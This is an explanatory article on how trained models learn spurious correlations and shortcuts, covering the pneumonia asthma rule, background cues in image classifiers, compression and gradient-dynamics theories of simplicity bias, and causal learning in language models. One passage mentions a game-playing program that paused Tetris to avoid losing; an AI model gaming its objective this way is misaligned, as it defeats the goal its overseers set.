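# How models that work as trained produce harmful outputs: spurious correlations, shortcuts and biased data

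## What the account claims and the terms it uses

A machine-learning model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a patient's record or a photograph, into an output, such as a risk estimate or the name of an object. To handle new cases, it applies rules that a training procedure extracted from examples, rather than rules that programmers wrote by hand. When a model produces a harmful output, machine-learning researchers often explain that it learned a real pattern in its training data and used it as training had rewarded, and that this did harm because the people who built or used the model had wanted something else. This explanation differs from the common one, since people tend to suspect a fault in the model.

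### The pneumonia models of the 1990s

In the 1990s a US research project set out to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the project's data, which came from the records of 14,199 adult inpatients at 78 hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Each record held 46 findings from around the time of admission, including age, temperature, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. It also showed whether the patient survived the stay, and about 11% died. The team trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Seven of the eight could each identify a lowest-risk tenth of the test patients, about 435 people, of whom no more than two died.

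The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the team decided not to use them on patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Another program in the project, which learned readable if-then rules, had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but the rule was true of the records because hospitals had usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A model that used the rule to decide who could go home might have sent away patients who needed hospital treatment to survive.

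The intensive-care explanation rests on medical judgement. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the project's doctors said the rule was "probably" a true pattern. They supposed that asthmatics also watch their breathing closely and seek help sooner. The evidence for the pattern itself is stronger. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, reanalysed the same hospital database and found the odds of death 20% lower for patients with asthma, 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower for those with a history of chest pain. The type of model they used made little difference to the result.

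### How training produces such a rule

A feature is a property of the input that a model has learned to detect and can use to produce its output, such as having asthma or being over 80. In the pneumonia project, clinicians chose the candidate properties in advance and listed them as columns in a table. A model that works on photographs or text has to learn to detect features from pixels or words. A label is the answer attached to a training example, which in the pneumonia project was "survived" or "died".

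The neural network that Cooper and colleagues trained was tiny by present standards. It took in 63 numbers per patient (17 of the 46 findings went in twice, once as a measurement and once as a category), passed them to eight intermediate units, and output an estimated probability of death between 0 and 1. The network computed this output from the values of the eight units, which form a representation, an internal numerical description of the input. About 600 adjustable weights connected the layers. Training repeatedly made small adjustments to the weights to move the output for each patient closer to the label, over 20,000 passes through the records.

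The training loss is the number that this procedure reduces. It measures how badly the model predicts its training data. For a network that learns by least squares, as this one did, it is the average squared error:

L = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where n is the number of patients, pᵢ the predicted probability that patient i dies, and yᵢ is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise.

The asthma rule follows from training a model to reduce its prediction error. Suppose a patient's other findings put the risk of death at 11%, and having asthma goes with 20% lower odds, which brings the risk down to about 9%. Over many such asthmatics, a model that ignores asthma and predicts 0.11 has an average squared error of 0.0823, while one that uses asthma and predicts 0.09 has an error of 0.0819. If a doctor, thinking of what happens to asthmatics without intensive care, insisted on a prediction of 0.20, the error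 would be 0.0940. Because training favors even small reductions in error, it moves the prediction toward 0.09 and away from the doctor's figure.

People choose what counts as an error, and that choice affects what a model learns. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, varied the penalty for labeling a patient "low risk" who then died. With equal penalties for both kinds of mistake, the program put 98.9% of test patients in the low-risk group, and nearly 10% of that group died. When the penalty for a missed death was 30 times as large, the group shrank to 34.9% of patients, of whom about 1% died. Overall accuracy fell from 90% to 45%, but the clinicians preferred the less accurate model. However, the records did not show how these patients would have fared at home, and changing the penalty could not supply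 that information.

Many of today's large models learn first from unlabelled data, meaning raw text, images or other records that nobody has assigned answers to. Parts of the data serve as the targets. A language model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to each word that might come next. The loss is high when the actual next word was given a low probability, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss over an enormous number of words. Models that connect images with language can learn from images and the captions that already accompanied them. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, a second does the same for the caption, and training makes the two lists more alike for true pairs and less alike for mismatched pairs.

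In either case, nobody specifies which features the model should use. If writers refer to nurses as "she" more often than as "he", a language model lowers its loss by giving "she" the higher probability after a mention of a nurse, whether or not its builders want it to.

### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

A spurious correlation is an association that holds in the training data but that people do not want a model to use, often because it fails elsewhere. It need not be a coincidence, and researchers dispute whether "spurious" is a fair word for associations as solid as the one between asthma and survival. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) give another medical example in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*. PREDICT, a model built on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease over five years. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes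 and takes blood-pressure medication, with certain readings for blood pressure and cholesterol, it estimates a risk of 15%. If the entry for medication is changed to "no", the estimate drops to 11%. The lower figure is not a reason for her to stop taking the medication, because doctors prescribe it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk but is not an input to the model.

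*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) traces many such associations to the way people assemble datasets, because some groups are over-represented or a small sample contains chance regularities. A common example is photographs of cows, most of which show grass. The cow is the core feature, the one people intend the model to use, and the grass is a spurious feature. Cows on beaches are a minority group, meaning examples in which the spurious correlation does not hold. If 95 out of 100 cow photographs show grass, a model that looks only for grass will recognise 95% of the cows but none of those on beaches. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which is zero in this example.

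Researchers in separate fields had reported failures of this kind for years under different names. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped them under the name shortcut learning. Its examples range from image recognition and language to hiring software and a game-playing program that paused Tetris to avoid losing. A shortcut is a decision rule based on a spurious correlation that scores well on ordinary tests and fails when conditions change. An ordinary test uses examples held back at random from the same collection as the training data. Such a test exposes overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its particular training examples, but it does not expose a shortcut, because the spurious correlation is also present in the held-back examples.

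Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this by training a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When position no longer indicated shape, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned position. Most people would have sorted the pictures by shape, but nothing in the training data favoured shape over position, or over the number of white pixels, which also differed because the moons were smaller. Researchers use the term underspecification when many different models fit the training and test data equally well but behave differently in use.

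The rule a network learns, out of those available, depends on its design and on simplicity bias, the tendency of neural network training to find simple decision rules before complex ones. For example, a convolutional network, the kind common in image recognition, could not have learned the position shortcut because of its design.

An older name for the problem is the Clever Hans effect, which means getting the right answer from an irrelevant cue. It is named after a German horse that appeared to do arithmetic in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was reading involuntary changes in its questioner's body language, and that it failed when it could not see the questioner or when the questioner did not know the answer.

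Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the collected data and the world or purpose they are meant to represent. A distribution shift is a change between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The pneumonia records had a dataset bias that could easily have led to a distribution shift. Their compilers entered zero when a patient's heart rate was normal and also when nobody had noted it down. As a result, 91% of the patients were listed with a heart rate of zero, and none with a rate between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues discovered this from an odd-looking curve in their model. If a hospital had entered a healthy patient's actual rate of 75, the model would have received a value that never appeared in its training data.

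### The four claims

The account consists of four claims, and each can be true or false whether or not anyone has established the others in a given case.

1. The pattern is in the data.
2. Using the pattern lowers the training loss.
3. The trained model uses the pattern.
4. Harm follows because people wanted something else.

The asthma case supports these claims unevenly. It is well established that the records contained the pattern. The arithmetic above shows that using it lowers the loss, and theorists have proved more generally that the best predictor can be one that relies on a spurious feature. The evidence that the trained models used the pattern varies by model. Anyone could read the asthma rule in the rule-based program, and the project's logistic regression, a simpler statistical model, had a visible weight on asthma with the same effect. A readable model that Caruana and colleagues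 trained two decades later also contained the pattern. Nobody found it in the neural networks, but the team inferred that it was there, reasoning that a more accurate model must have learned whatever a less accurate one had. They decided against the networks because these might contain other such patterns that the team could not see, perhaps one about pregnant women. Although this is the most familiar illustration of the account, no patient was harmed, since the project put neither the networks nor the uncorrected rule to use.

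The case clearly shows that a model can predict correctly and still estimate the wrong risk for a decision. In the terms of van Geloven and colleagues, the models estimated risk "under current care", while a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk without that care. The researchers knew about this difference. Ambrosino and colleagues wrote that any model trained on these records had actually learned to predict death among inpatients, and Cooper and colleagues stated the assumption needed to apply the models to admissions: a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. For asthmatics that was probably false. Whether the asthma rule was a mistake depends on how the model is used. Caruana points out that an insurer who wanted to forecast deaths and costs under existing care would have been right to use the same model with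 the rule left in.

The model's behaviour was reasonable only in the sense that its rule fitted the data and objective people had supplied. Calling it reasonable does not imply that the model understood asthma or had any intention, good or bad, and does not excuse anyone who uses the model for a purpose its data did not suit.

A malfunction, by contrast, is a departure from what the training objective and data rewarded. Examples would be a coding error that swapped the columns for asthma and diabetes, or an arbitrary blind spot. The pneumonia project produced something close to such a blind spot. In one of its eight models, the search procedure left out the patient's age, a strong predictor that the other seven all used, and the model could not single out any group of likely survivors smaller than 36% of the patients. More faithful training on the same data would fix a failure like that,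 but it would reinforce the asthma rule.

Different kinds of evidence support different parts of the account. A mathematical proof can show that using a pattern lowers the loss under stated assumptions about the data, but not that real data meet those assumptions. Experimenters who plant a cue in the training data know it is there and can test whether the model uses it by changing the cue and watching the output, but planted cues may be cleaner than anything in ordinary data. Measurements inside a model can show that it represents a feature, but this doesn't establish that its outputs depend on the feature. Field studies and audits record harm to actual people, usually without access to the training data, so the cause often has to be inferred. Trials of remedies can also help identify the cause. If harmful errors disappear when engineers stop a model from using one feature, and little else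 about the model has changed, that feature was probably responsible.

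## Theory: why using every predictive feature lowers the training loss

The account's second claim, that using a pattern lowers the training loss, holds for many spurious features besides asthma. The theory behind it also helps answer whether more training data would solve the problem.

### An animal's shape and its background

Suppose a model has to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels, and the two are equally common. The animal's shape, as far as the model can make it out, indicates the right label in 90% of the photographs. The background, grass or sand, indicates the right label in 95%. Suppose also that the two cues are independent given the label, meaning that among photographs of cows, the background is misleading equally often whether or not the shape is, and the same is true for camels.

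Out of 1,000 such photographs, both cues are right in 855, only the background in 95, only the shape in 45, and neither in 5. The cues therefore disagree in 140 photographs, and the background is right in 95 of them. The rule that makes the fewest mistakes always follows the background and ignores the shape. It is right 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a rule based on shape alone.

A model that outputs probabilities can do better still by using both cues, because the shape affects how confident it should be. The best estimate is 99% for the indicated label when the cues agree, and 68% for the background's label when they do not. Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, prove the general formula for two cues that are independent given the label:

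log-odds(label | both cues) = log-odds(label | shape) + log-odds(label | background) − log-odds(label)

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that a label is right to the probability that it is wrong. The last term is zero here because the labels are equally common. The formula weights each cue by how well it predicts the label in the training data, whether or not people consider the cue relevant.

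Suppose people use the model in a region where both animals stand on grass and sand equally often. The background no longer helps identify the animal, but the model still relies on it. The table gives the average squared error, the loss measure from the pneumonia example, for the best predictor that uses each set of cues.

| Cues used | Correct in training | Correct in use | Error in training | Error in use |
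|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 90% | 90% | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| Background only | 95% | 50% | 0.0475 | 0.4525 |
| Both | 95% | 50% | 0.0355 | 0.2618 |

The predictor that uses both cues has the lowest training error. In use, its error is higher than 0.25, the error of a model that always predicts 50%.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper on software that chooses a solution method for each problem, contains a short proof that such damage is not limited to this example. Once a feature has lost all relation to the answer, a predictor's squared error is the sum of two parts: the error it would have with that feature averaged out, and the variation that the feature causes in its output. In the example, the error of 0.262 is the sum of 0.149 and 0.113. The second part is above zero for any predictor that relies on the feature. If a feature remains partly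 informative, the proof covers only the part of its information that has gone stale.

A correlation that reverses does more harm than one that disappears. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) shows that if a predictor gains from a spurious cue when the cue goes with the label, it must lose when the cue goes against it. Eastwood and colleagues simulated this with one cue that was always 75% accurate and another that was 95% accurate in one training set, 70% in a second and 10% in the test. An ordinarily trained network got 9.9% of the test cases right, while a method that seeks features stable across environments got about 75%. The unstable cue was still informative at test time, because anyone who knew it had reversed could have scored 90% by predicting the opposite.

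The background improves the best predictor only because the shape does not always identify the label. If it did, simplicity bias might still lead a network to learn the background. The assumption that the shape and background are independent given the label only simplifies the calculation. If poor light obscured both in the same photographs, combining them would help less, but any information about the label that the background added to the shape would still lower the loss.

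### Learning as compression

The table compares the best possible predictors, which a network could find only with ample data. With less data, a rule's complexity matters as well as its accuracy. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how the two trade off. The theory is based on the minimum description length principle, under which the best explanation of some data is the one that compresses it most.

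Imagine that two people have the same N photographs but only one has the labels, and she wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. She can send a model first, and then whatever further information he needs to recover the exact labels from the model's predictions. A label costs few bits if the model gave it a high probability: about 0.07 bits at a probability of 0.95, 1 bit at 0.5 and 4.3 bits at 0.05. Some of this cost is unavoidable, since even the best predictor is sometimes unsure. That part is the same whichever model she sends, so the choice depends on the rest:

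total cost = bits to describe the model + N × excess bits per example

For the cows and camels, the best predictor that uses both cues needs an average of 0.17 bits per photograph. Using only the background adds 0.12 bits per photograph, and using only the shape adds 0.30. These extra bits accumulate with every example, while the length of the model's description stays fixed. As the number of examples N rises, the choice that needs the fewest total bits therefore moves from simple, rough models to complex, accurate ones.

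Marty and colleagues apply this to data from a mixture of environments, meaning conditions of collection, such as different hospitals, in which a spurious feature may relate to the label differently. They compare three models:

- The spurious model uses a simple feature such as the background, and relies on whichever environment is most common in the data. It is cheap to describe and fails when the mix of environments changes.
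- The robust model uses only features whose relation to the label is the same everywhere, such as the animal's anatomy. It costs more to describe.
- The Bayes-optimal model uses everything in the input. It works out which environment an example probably came from and applies the correlations that hold there. It predicts the training data best, costs the most to describe, and can fail in an environment it has never met.

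Some invented numbers show what follows. Let the three models cost 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 bits to describe, with excess costs of 0.20, 0.05 and 0 bits per example. The total costs in bits are then:

| Training examples | Spurious | Robust | Bayes-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 10,500 | 100,000 |
| 500,000 | 101,000 | 35,000 | 100,000 |
| 5,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 260,000 | 100,000 |

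The robust model requires the fewest total bits only between 60,000 and 1.8 million examples. Below that range there is too little data to justify learning anatomy, and above it there is enough to justify learning the peculiarities of each environment. If the robust model took 80,000 bits to describe instead of 10,000, no amount of data would favour it, and the best choice would switch straight from the spurious model to the Bayes-optimal one at 495,000 examples.

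To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained small networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was below 5. They coloured the digits red or green, and the colour that marked digits below 5 in one environment marked the other digits in a second environment. In one experiment, 75% of the images came from one environment, so a rule based on colour alone would be right 75% of the time, while the digit's shape always gave the right label. The networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on more.

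In a second experiment the two environments were equally common, which made colour useless on its own. The team also flipped 15% of the labels, so shape predicted the label at most 85% of the time. Each image now carried a watermark, a 32-pixel column showing one of 50 patterns reserved for that image's environment. The watermark did not predict the label by itself, but a network that had memorised all 100 patterns could tell which colour code applied and read the label from the colour. The networks relied on shape most at intermediate amounts of data, and with still more data they relied on the watermark instead.

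The researchers measured a network's reliance on a feature by shuffling that feature among the test images and recording how far accuracy fell. They then varied the label noise, the balance of environments and the number of watermark patterns. The dataset sizes at which the networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the sizes the theory predicted. Adding watermark patterns delayed the switch away from shape, as the theory implies, because the Bayes-optimal model then needed a longer description.

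This is good evidence for the theory in a very simple setting. The theory's main assumption is that real networks behave like good compressors, and the experiment tests this less directly than the correlation may suggest. Nobody can compute the shortest description of a network, so the team estimated it from learning curves. They trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra loss on new examples before the network had fully learned the feature. By this measure, a simple feature is one that a network learns from few examples. The experiment therefore shows that how quickly a network learns each feature on its own, together with the feature's accuracy, predicts which one it will use when all are present, but not that networks find the shortest possible description.

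The theory also assumes that the candidate models use separate features and that networks switch abruptly from one model to another. The trained networks changed gradually, probably because they mixed features near the switch, and features in ordinary photographs or text may not separate so neatly. All the networks had two hidden layers, because the method requires training from scratch at many dataset sizes. A model's description length also depends on what the learner starts with. Marty and colleagues suggest that a network already trained on varied data has learned structure that shortens the description of a robust model. By the same reasoning, earlier training could also shorten the description of the Bayes-optimal model and make a network abandon the robust one sooner.

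### Whether more data cures the problem

On the compression theory, larger datasets make only some spurious features fade, though many people hope they will remove them all. Simple shortcuts fade when the intended features predict better, as in the first digit experiment. A complex feature of the environment can persist if it resolves doubt that the intended features leave. The theory therefore contradicts the argument that, with enough data, the true causal structure must become the shortest description, because information about where an example came from can shorten the description further.

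Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, make an argument against this hope that does not depend on compression. They trained networks on coloured digits whose colour matched the label in 80% of one training set, 90% of another and 10% of the test set. Ordinary training gave 87% accuracy on the training data and 17% on the test set. More images of the same kind would not have helped, and Krueger and colleagues point out that more kinds of data might not either. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so even with an unlimited range of environments, what the network learns depends on how common each environment is. If nearly all the data came from the original two training sets, the network would still use colour.

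*OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, an online discussion that quotes a later version of the argument, gives an example. People in shorts buy ice cream 90% of the time when it is sunny and 25% of the time when it is not, and the model's data records the shorts but not the weather. Suppose 80% of the shorts-wearers in the data were out in the sun. The best prediction for someone in shorts is then 77%. In a cloudier town, where only 20% of them are in the sun, the best prediction is 38%. Adding an equal amount of data from the cloudy town moves the model's prediction to about 58%, which is wrong in both towns. Adding more data from both makes the estimate more precise but leaves it at about 58%. A model that was also given the town for each record could learn both figures.

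The example also illustrates what some researchers call causal confusion. Shorts predict ice-cream sales, but handing out free shorts would not increase sales, because the weather drives both. Like the pneumonia models, a model that relies on shorts could forecast well but be useless for deciding what to do. The risk is especially high for a system that acts on its own predictions, because its actions can break the correlations it learned.

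One objection in the same discussion is that a deep network can infer a hidden cause. It might construct a variable like "sunny weather" from shorts, sunscreen and ice cream without ever observing the sky. The reply is that a network trained on fixed data can form such a variable, but the data cannot confirm that it is the right one unless they are labelled by environment or include the results of interventions. The watermark experiment partly supports both sides. When the input contained a trace of the environment, the networks learned to infer the environment without being told it. But they learned a code for two particular environments, which would not help in a third.

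*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) shows that pooling datasets can create a correlation between relevant and irrelevant features, even when the two are unrelated within each dataset. If one laboratory films robots lifting cups on white tables and another films them lifting blocks on black tables, the colour of the table predicts the object in the combined data but not in either dataset alone. The correlation is stronger when each dataset is narrow, and its upper limit falls towards zero as the datasets share more features. Collecting more data of the right kind can therefore help, but someone has to know which features need to overlap.

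### Whether text teaches models about causes

Language models may be a special case, because their training data include a lot of writing about causes. Scientific papers report experiments, textbooks explain why correlation is not causation, and programmers describe how they tracked down a bug. A model that predicts such text well has to learn something about causes, just as people learn most of their science by reading.

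The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that a system fitted only to observed data cannot get beyond association, whatever its objective. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, respond that passively received data can still include other people's experiments. They trained a network to imitate an expert working with systems of five linked variables. The expert set each variable in turn, watched the effects, and then chose the best way to raise a target variable. In the training examples, variable D never influenced variable E. When the researchers let the network act in systems where D was the strongest influence on E, it discovered the link by experiment and came close to the best possible reward.

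Explanations helped even when the rewards did not show which property mattered. In another of their tests, the rewarded object always differed from the rest in colour, shape and texture at once. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose objects by shape, and those given explanations about texture chose by texture. The team also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. After four worked examples, it could identify the relevant property by experiment, even if that property had not been relevant in any of the examples, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

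These results refute the claim that passive training can never teach a usable method for finding causes, but they do not show that it removes spurious features. The networks succeeded because they could intervene at test time, and Lampinen and colleagues say that confounding, in which a hidden common cause produces a misleading correlation, remains a difficulty for passive learners. Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, goes further and argues that training on text resembles experimentation. Because a language model sees similar passages in many contexts, it can learn which changes in wording affect what follows. This could explain how a model picks up causal structure, but the variation comes from writers' choices, and nobody has arranged it to separate a cause from the things that usually accompany it.

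Scores on causal reasoning tests have been hard to interpret. *Caliper* (2026) cites a benchmark of causal questions on which GPT-4 scored 62% and the smaller LLaMa-1 scored 44%. The larger model may have reasoned better about causes, or it may have known more about familiar word pairs such as "smoking" and "cancer", and the benchmark could not show which. *CausalFlip* (2026) also warns that models can score well on causal tests by exploiting spurious correlations in the questions.

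A test that requires a model to investigate avoids part of this difficulty. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, gave current models simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, whose output had dropped. A model could run 15 experiments on about 25 controls before recommending a repair. The researchers assigned causal roles to the controls at random, so general knowledge helped little, and a repair chosen from correlations alone usually failed. To pass, a model had to recover at least 90% of the possible improvement and give a largely correct account of the causes. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Yet Claude Opus 5.5 got 98% on a separate set of questions that specified what to find out and let it collect data.

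Misleading correlations were not the main obstacle, however. GPT-6 Astra found a working repair 56% of the time in systems where the observed correlation pointed in the wrong direction, but 6% of the time where two independent causes each needed fixing. The strongest models often tested the right controls but missed the right setting or combination. These models also had further training after learning from text, so we cannot tell from their results how much of their causal skill came from the text alone.

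A model that has causal knowledge can still lower its loss by using correlations. A language model could learn from medical textbooks that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and from hospital records that asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually survive. The first lowers its loss when it predicts textbook text, and the second when it predicts outcomes in the records. Training on more text of both kinds would strengthen both, but would not determine which one the model relies on when a doctor asks whether a patient with both conditions can safely go home.

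## Theory: why training favours easy features over better ones

In the cow and camel example, the background predicted the label better than the shape did, so the best predictor relied on it. But networks also learn cues that predict the label less well than another feature in the same data. These cases are hard to reconcile with the account's second claim, because a model that ignored the cue could have reached a loss at least as low. Networks learn these weaker cues because of how gradient training changes a model through repeated small adjustments to its weights.

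### The first step of training

Suppose the model receives each photograph as two numbers. The first is the core feature, b_c × y, where y is the label (+1 for a cow, −1 for a camel). Its sign always matches the label. The second is the spurious feature, b_s × a, where a is the background (+1 for grass, −1 for sand) and equals y with probability p. The features' strengths, b_c and b_s, are only the sizes of these numbers. A background that fills most of a photograph affects more pixels than the animal does, so its strength is larger.

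A linear model multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and predicts "cow" if the total is positive. Both weights start at zero, and at that point every example has an equal say in the first adjustment. Each one pulls the weights towards its own two numbers multiplied by its label. The pull on the first weight is always b_c. The pull on the second is b_s when the background matches the label and −b_s when it does not, which averages b_s(2p − 1). The first step therefore moves the weights in the direction

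(b_c, b_s(2p − 1))

An example's margin is the model's output multiplied by the label, so a positive margin means a correct answer. Leaving aside the size of the step, an example with a misleading background gets

margin = b_c² − b_s²(2p − 1)

With b_c = 1, b_s = 2 and p = 0.95, the margin is 1 − 4 × 0.9 = −2.6, and the model gets the example wrong. Examples with the usual background get a margin of 4.6. After one step the model is right 95% of the time, although the core feature alone would make it right every time. If b_s were 1 instead of 2, the background would carry the same information about the label, but the core feature would outweigh it by a margin of 0.1 and the model would make no mistakes.

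Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a similar condition for very wide networks, using an approximation in which the weights barely move. If the spurious feature's strength, multiplied by (2p − 1), exceeds the core feature's strength, the expected margin of minority examples is negative for an initial period of training, though the proof doesn't specify how long. They also trained an image network on Waterbirds, a standard benchmark of land and water birds on land or water backgrounds, and recorded its responses to the bird and the background separately. The response to the background settled much sooner.

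### When the early preference lasts

In the two-number example, the mistake is temporary. Once the model uses the background to classify 95% of the photographs correctly, those photographs contribute little to the loss, and the remaining 5% start to pull the weights away from the background. A linear model that can classify all its training examples correctly gradually approaches the max-margin solution, which is the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Here that solution has a weight of 1 on the core feature and 0 on the background.

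Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show how the preference can become permanent. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One number was always the label, 1 or −1. Another was a cue, 10 or −10, whose sign matched the label 90% of the time. The other 298 were random noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model classified every training example correctly, but it scored below 40% on test data in which the cue's sign matched the label only 10% of the time.

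The max-margin solution explains this result. A weight of 0.1 on the cue gives a margin of 1 to each of the 900 or so examples where the cue is right, while the core feature would need a weight of 1. The model can memorise the other 100 or so examples, where the cue is wrong, from their noise. If it adds one such example's 298 noise values to its weights, that example's margin rises by about 298, but the output for any other example typically shifts by only about 17, up or down at random. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution relies more on the cue than on the core feature when the group of exceptions is small enough, the cue is large enough and there is enough noise.

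Memorising does not help with new examples, because their noise is different. The model was right on about 90% of test examples where the cue was right and about 30% where it was wrong. On new data with the same mix as the training set, its accuracy would be 84%, compared with 100% from using the core feature. The model had 300 weights and 1,000 training examples, so its shortcut cannot be due to having more weights than examples, which is a common explanation among researchers. The training loss contributed to the shortcut, as well as the data. Puli and colleagues prove that a linear model with the same margin on every training example would have to use only the core feature. Ordinary training does not favour equal margins, because its loss keeps falling as any margin grows.

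Networks can also ignore a complex feature that is just as reliable as a simple one. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts an experiment by Shah and colleagues (2020), who joined pictures in pairs so that a handwritten 0 always went with a car and a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the label perfectly. The trained networks used only the digit, and replacing the vehicle did not change their answers. Using larger networks, combining networks and applying several standard training techniques did not change this. The 2026 paper did find networks that use the vehicle, by treating the top-ranked components of a network as its most important features, so the neglect is avoidable.

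Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, help explain why larger networks did no better. They studied networks with one layer of intermediate units, or neurons, whose weights start very small. At first the neurons hardly affect one another, and those pointing in a few directions set by the data grow much faster than the rest. Adding neurons does not increase the number of these directions, so a wider network mostly gains more copies of the same few features.

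### A simple cue and a feature that needs two inputs

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow this competition through a whole training run. Each input is a list of d values, all 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither value predicts the label by itself, so a neuron has to combine them. The third value is a cue that matches the label in all but a minority λ of examples. The remaining values are random.

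LaBonte and Muthukumar divide the training of a two-layer network on these data into three phases:

- In a very short opening phase, each neuron's weight on the cue comes to have the same sign as the weight on the neuron's own output, so that the two reinforce each other.
- The weights on the cue then grow exponentially. The weights for the XOR signal also multiply at each step, but the cue has a head start that is larger by a factor of about √d, or ten when there are 100 values. By the end of this phase, the network's answers depend entirely on the cue.
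- The last phase takes up most of the training. The network already classifies the majority examples confidently, so they no longer push the weights much. Growth of the cue slows, and growth of the XOR signal almost stops.

Their main theorem states that, as d increases, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority. This happens even with enough training examples that a network could learn XOR if the cue were absent.

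The theorem applies only to extreme correlations, in which the minority share shrinks towards zero faster than 1/log d. Only the last phase needs this assumption. When LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated training with a larger, fixed minority share, the weights on the cue rose and then fell, and several neurons learned the XOR signal. The network still kept the cue, with some neurons carrying it and others carrying the signal. Methods that retrain only a network's last layer rely on this kind of separation.

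How long the better feature takes to emerge depends on the size of the minority. For a simplified, single-neuron version, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive that the signal grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the minority's share of the data. By this formula, the signal grows less than a quarter as fast with a 1% minority as with a 10% minority, and about a twenty-ninth as fast with a 0.1% minority.

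*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes a similar mechanism, in which the examples that contradict a shortcut have relatively more influence on training once the network has fully learned the shortcut. This can be enough to overcome simplicity bias in capable models. Whether it happens may depend on how easily a network can memorise the exceptions. The XOR network was trained on new examples at every step, so it could not memorise them. The linear model of Puli and colleagues was trained repeatedly on the same 1,000 examples and used noise to fit the exceptions, which then did little to make it learn the core feature.

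### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) say that which features a network uses is determined by how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data (predictivity) and how easily the network can extract it from the input (availability). They measure the effect of availability by comparing a network's reliance on a feature with that of the statistically best classifier for the same data. They call the excess reliance "shortcut bias".

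In one set of experiments, researchers built inputs from two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut. The core feature indicated the label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but they multiplied the shortcut by a factor 64 times as large as the core feature's. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks.

They then tested the idea with pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape gave a clue to the label. When the two colours were equally predictive, an image network favoured the circle more as the circle's relative size increased. When the circle's availability was four times the square's, the network favoured the circle even if its colour was less predictive than the square's. This could help explain why image networks often rely on backgrounds, which tend to cover more of a picture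 than the object does.

Linear models showed little of this bias. The first-step calculation describes only the start of training, and because these inputs contained only the two features, with no noise to memorise, a linear model could later correct its early preference. Networks with a nonlinear layer stayed biased. Using several approximations, Hermann and colleagues calculate that the more available feature has the greater influence on such a network when its availability multiplied by μ exceeds the same product for the other feature, where μ is the distance of each class's average from the dividing line. Predictivities of 90% and 85% correspond to μ values of about 1.28 and 1.04, so the less predictive feature has more influence once it is about 1.24 times as available.

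The argument is weaker for ordinary photographs. Hermann and colleagues found that networks trained on Waterbirds relied on the background more than its predictivity justified, and inferred that the background was more available. On its own, this inference would be circular, because the only evidence of availability is the preference it is supposed to explain. So they also altered the pictures by enlarging the birds, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour. Each change improved accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background.

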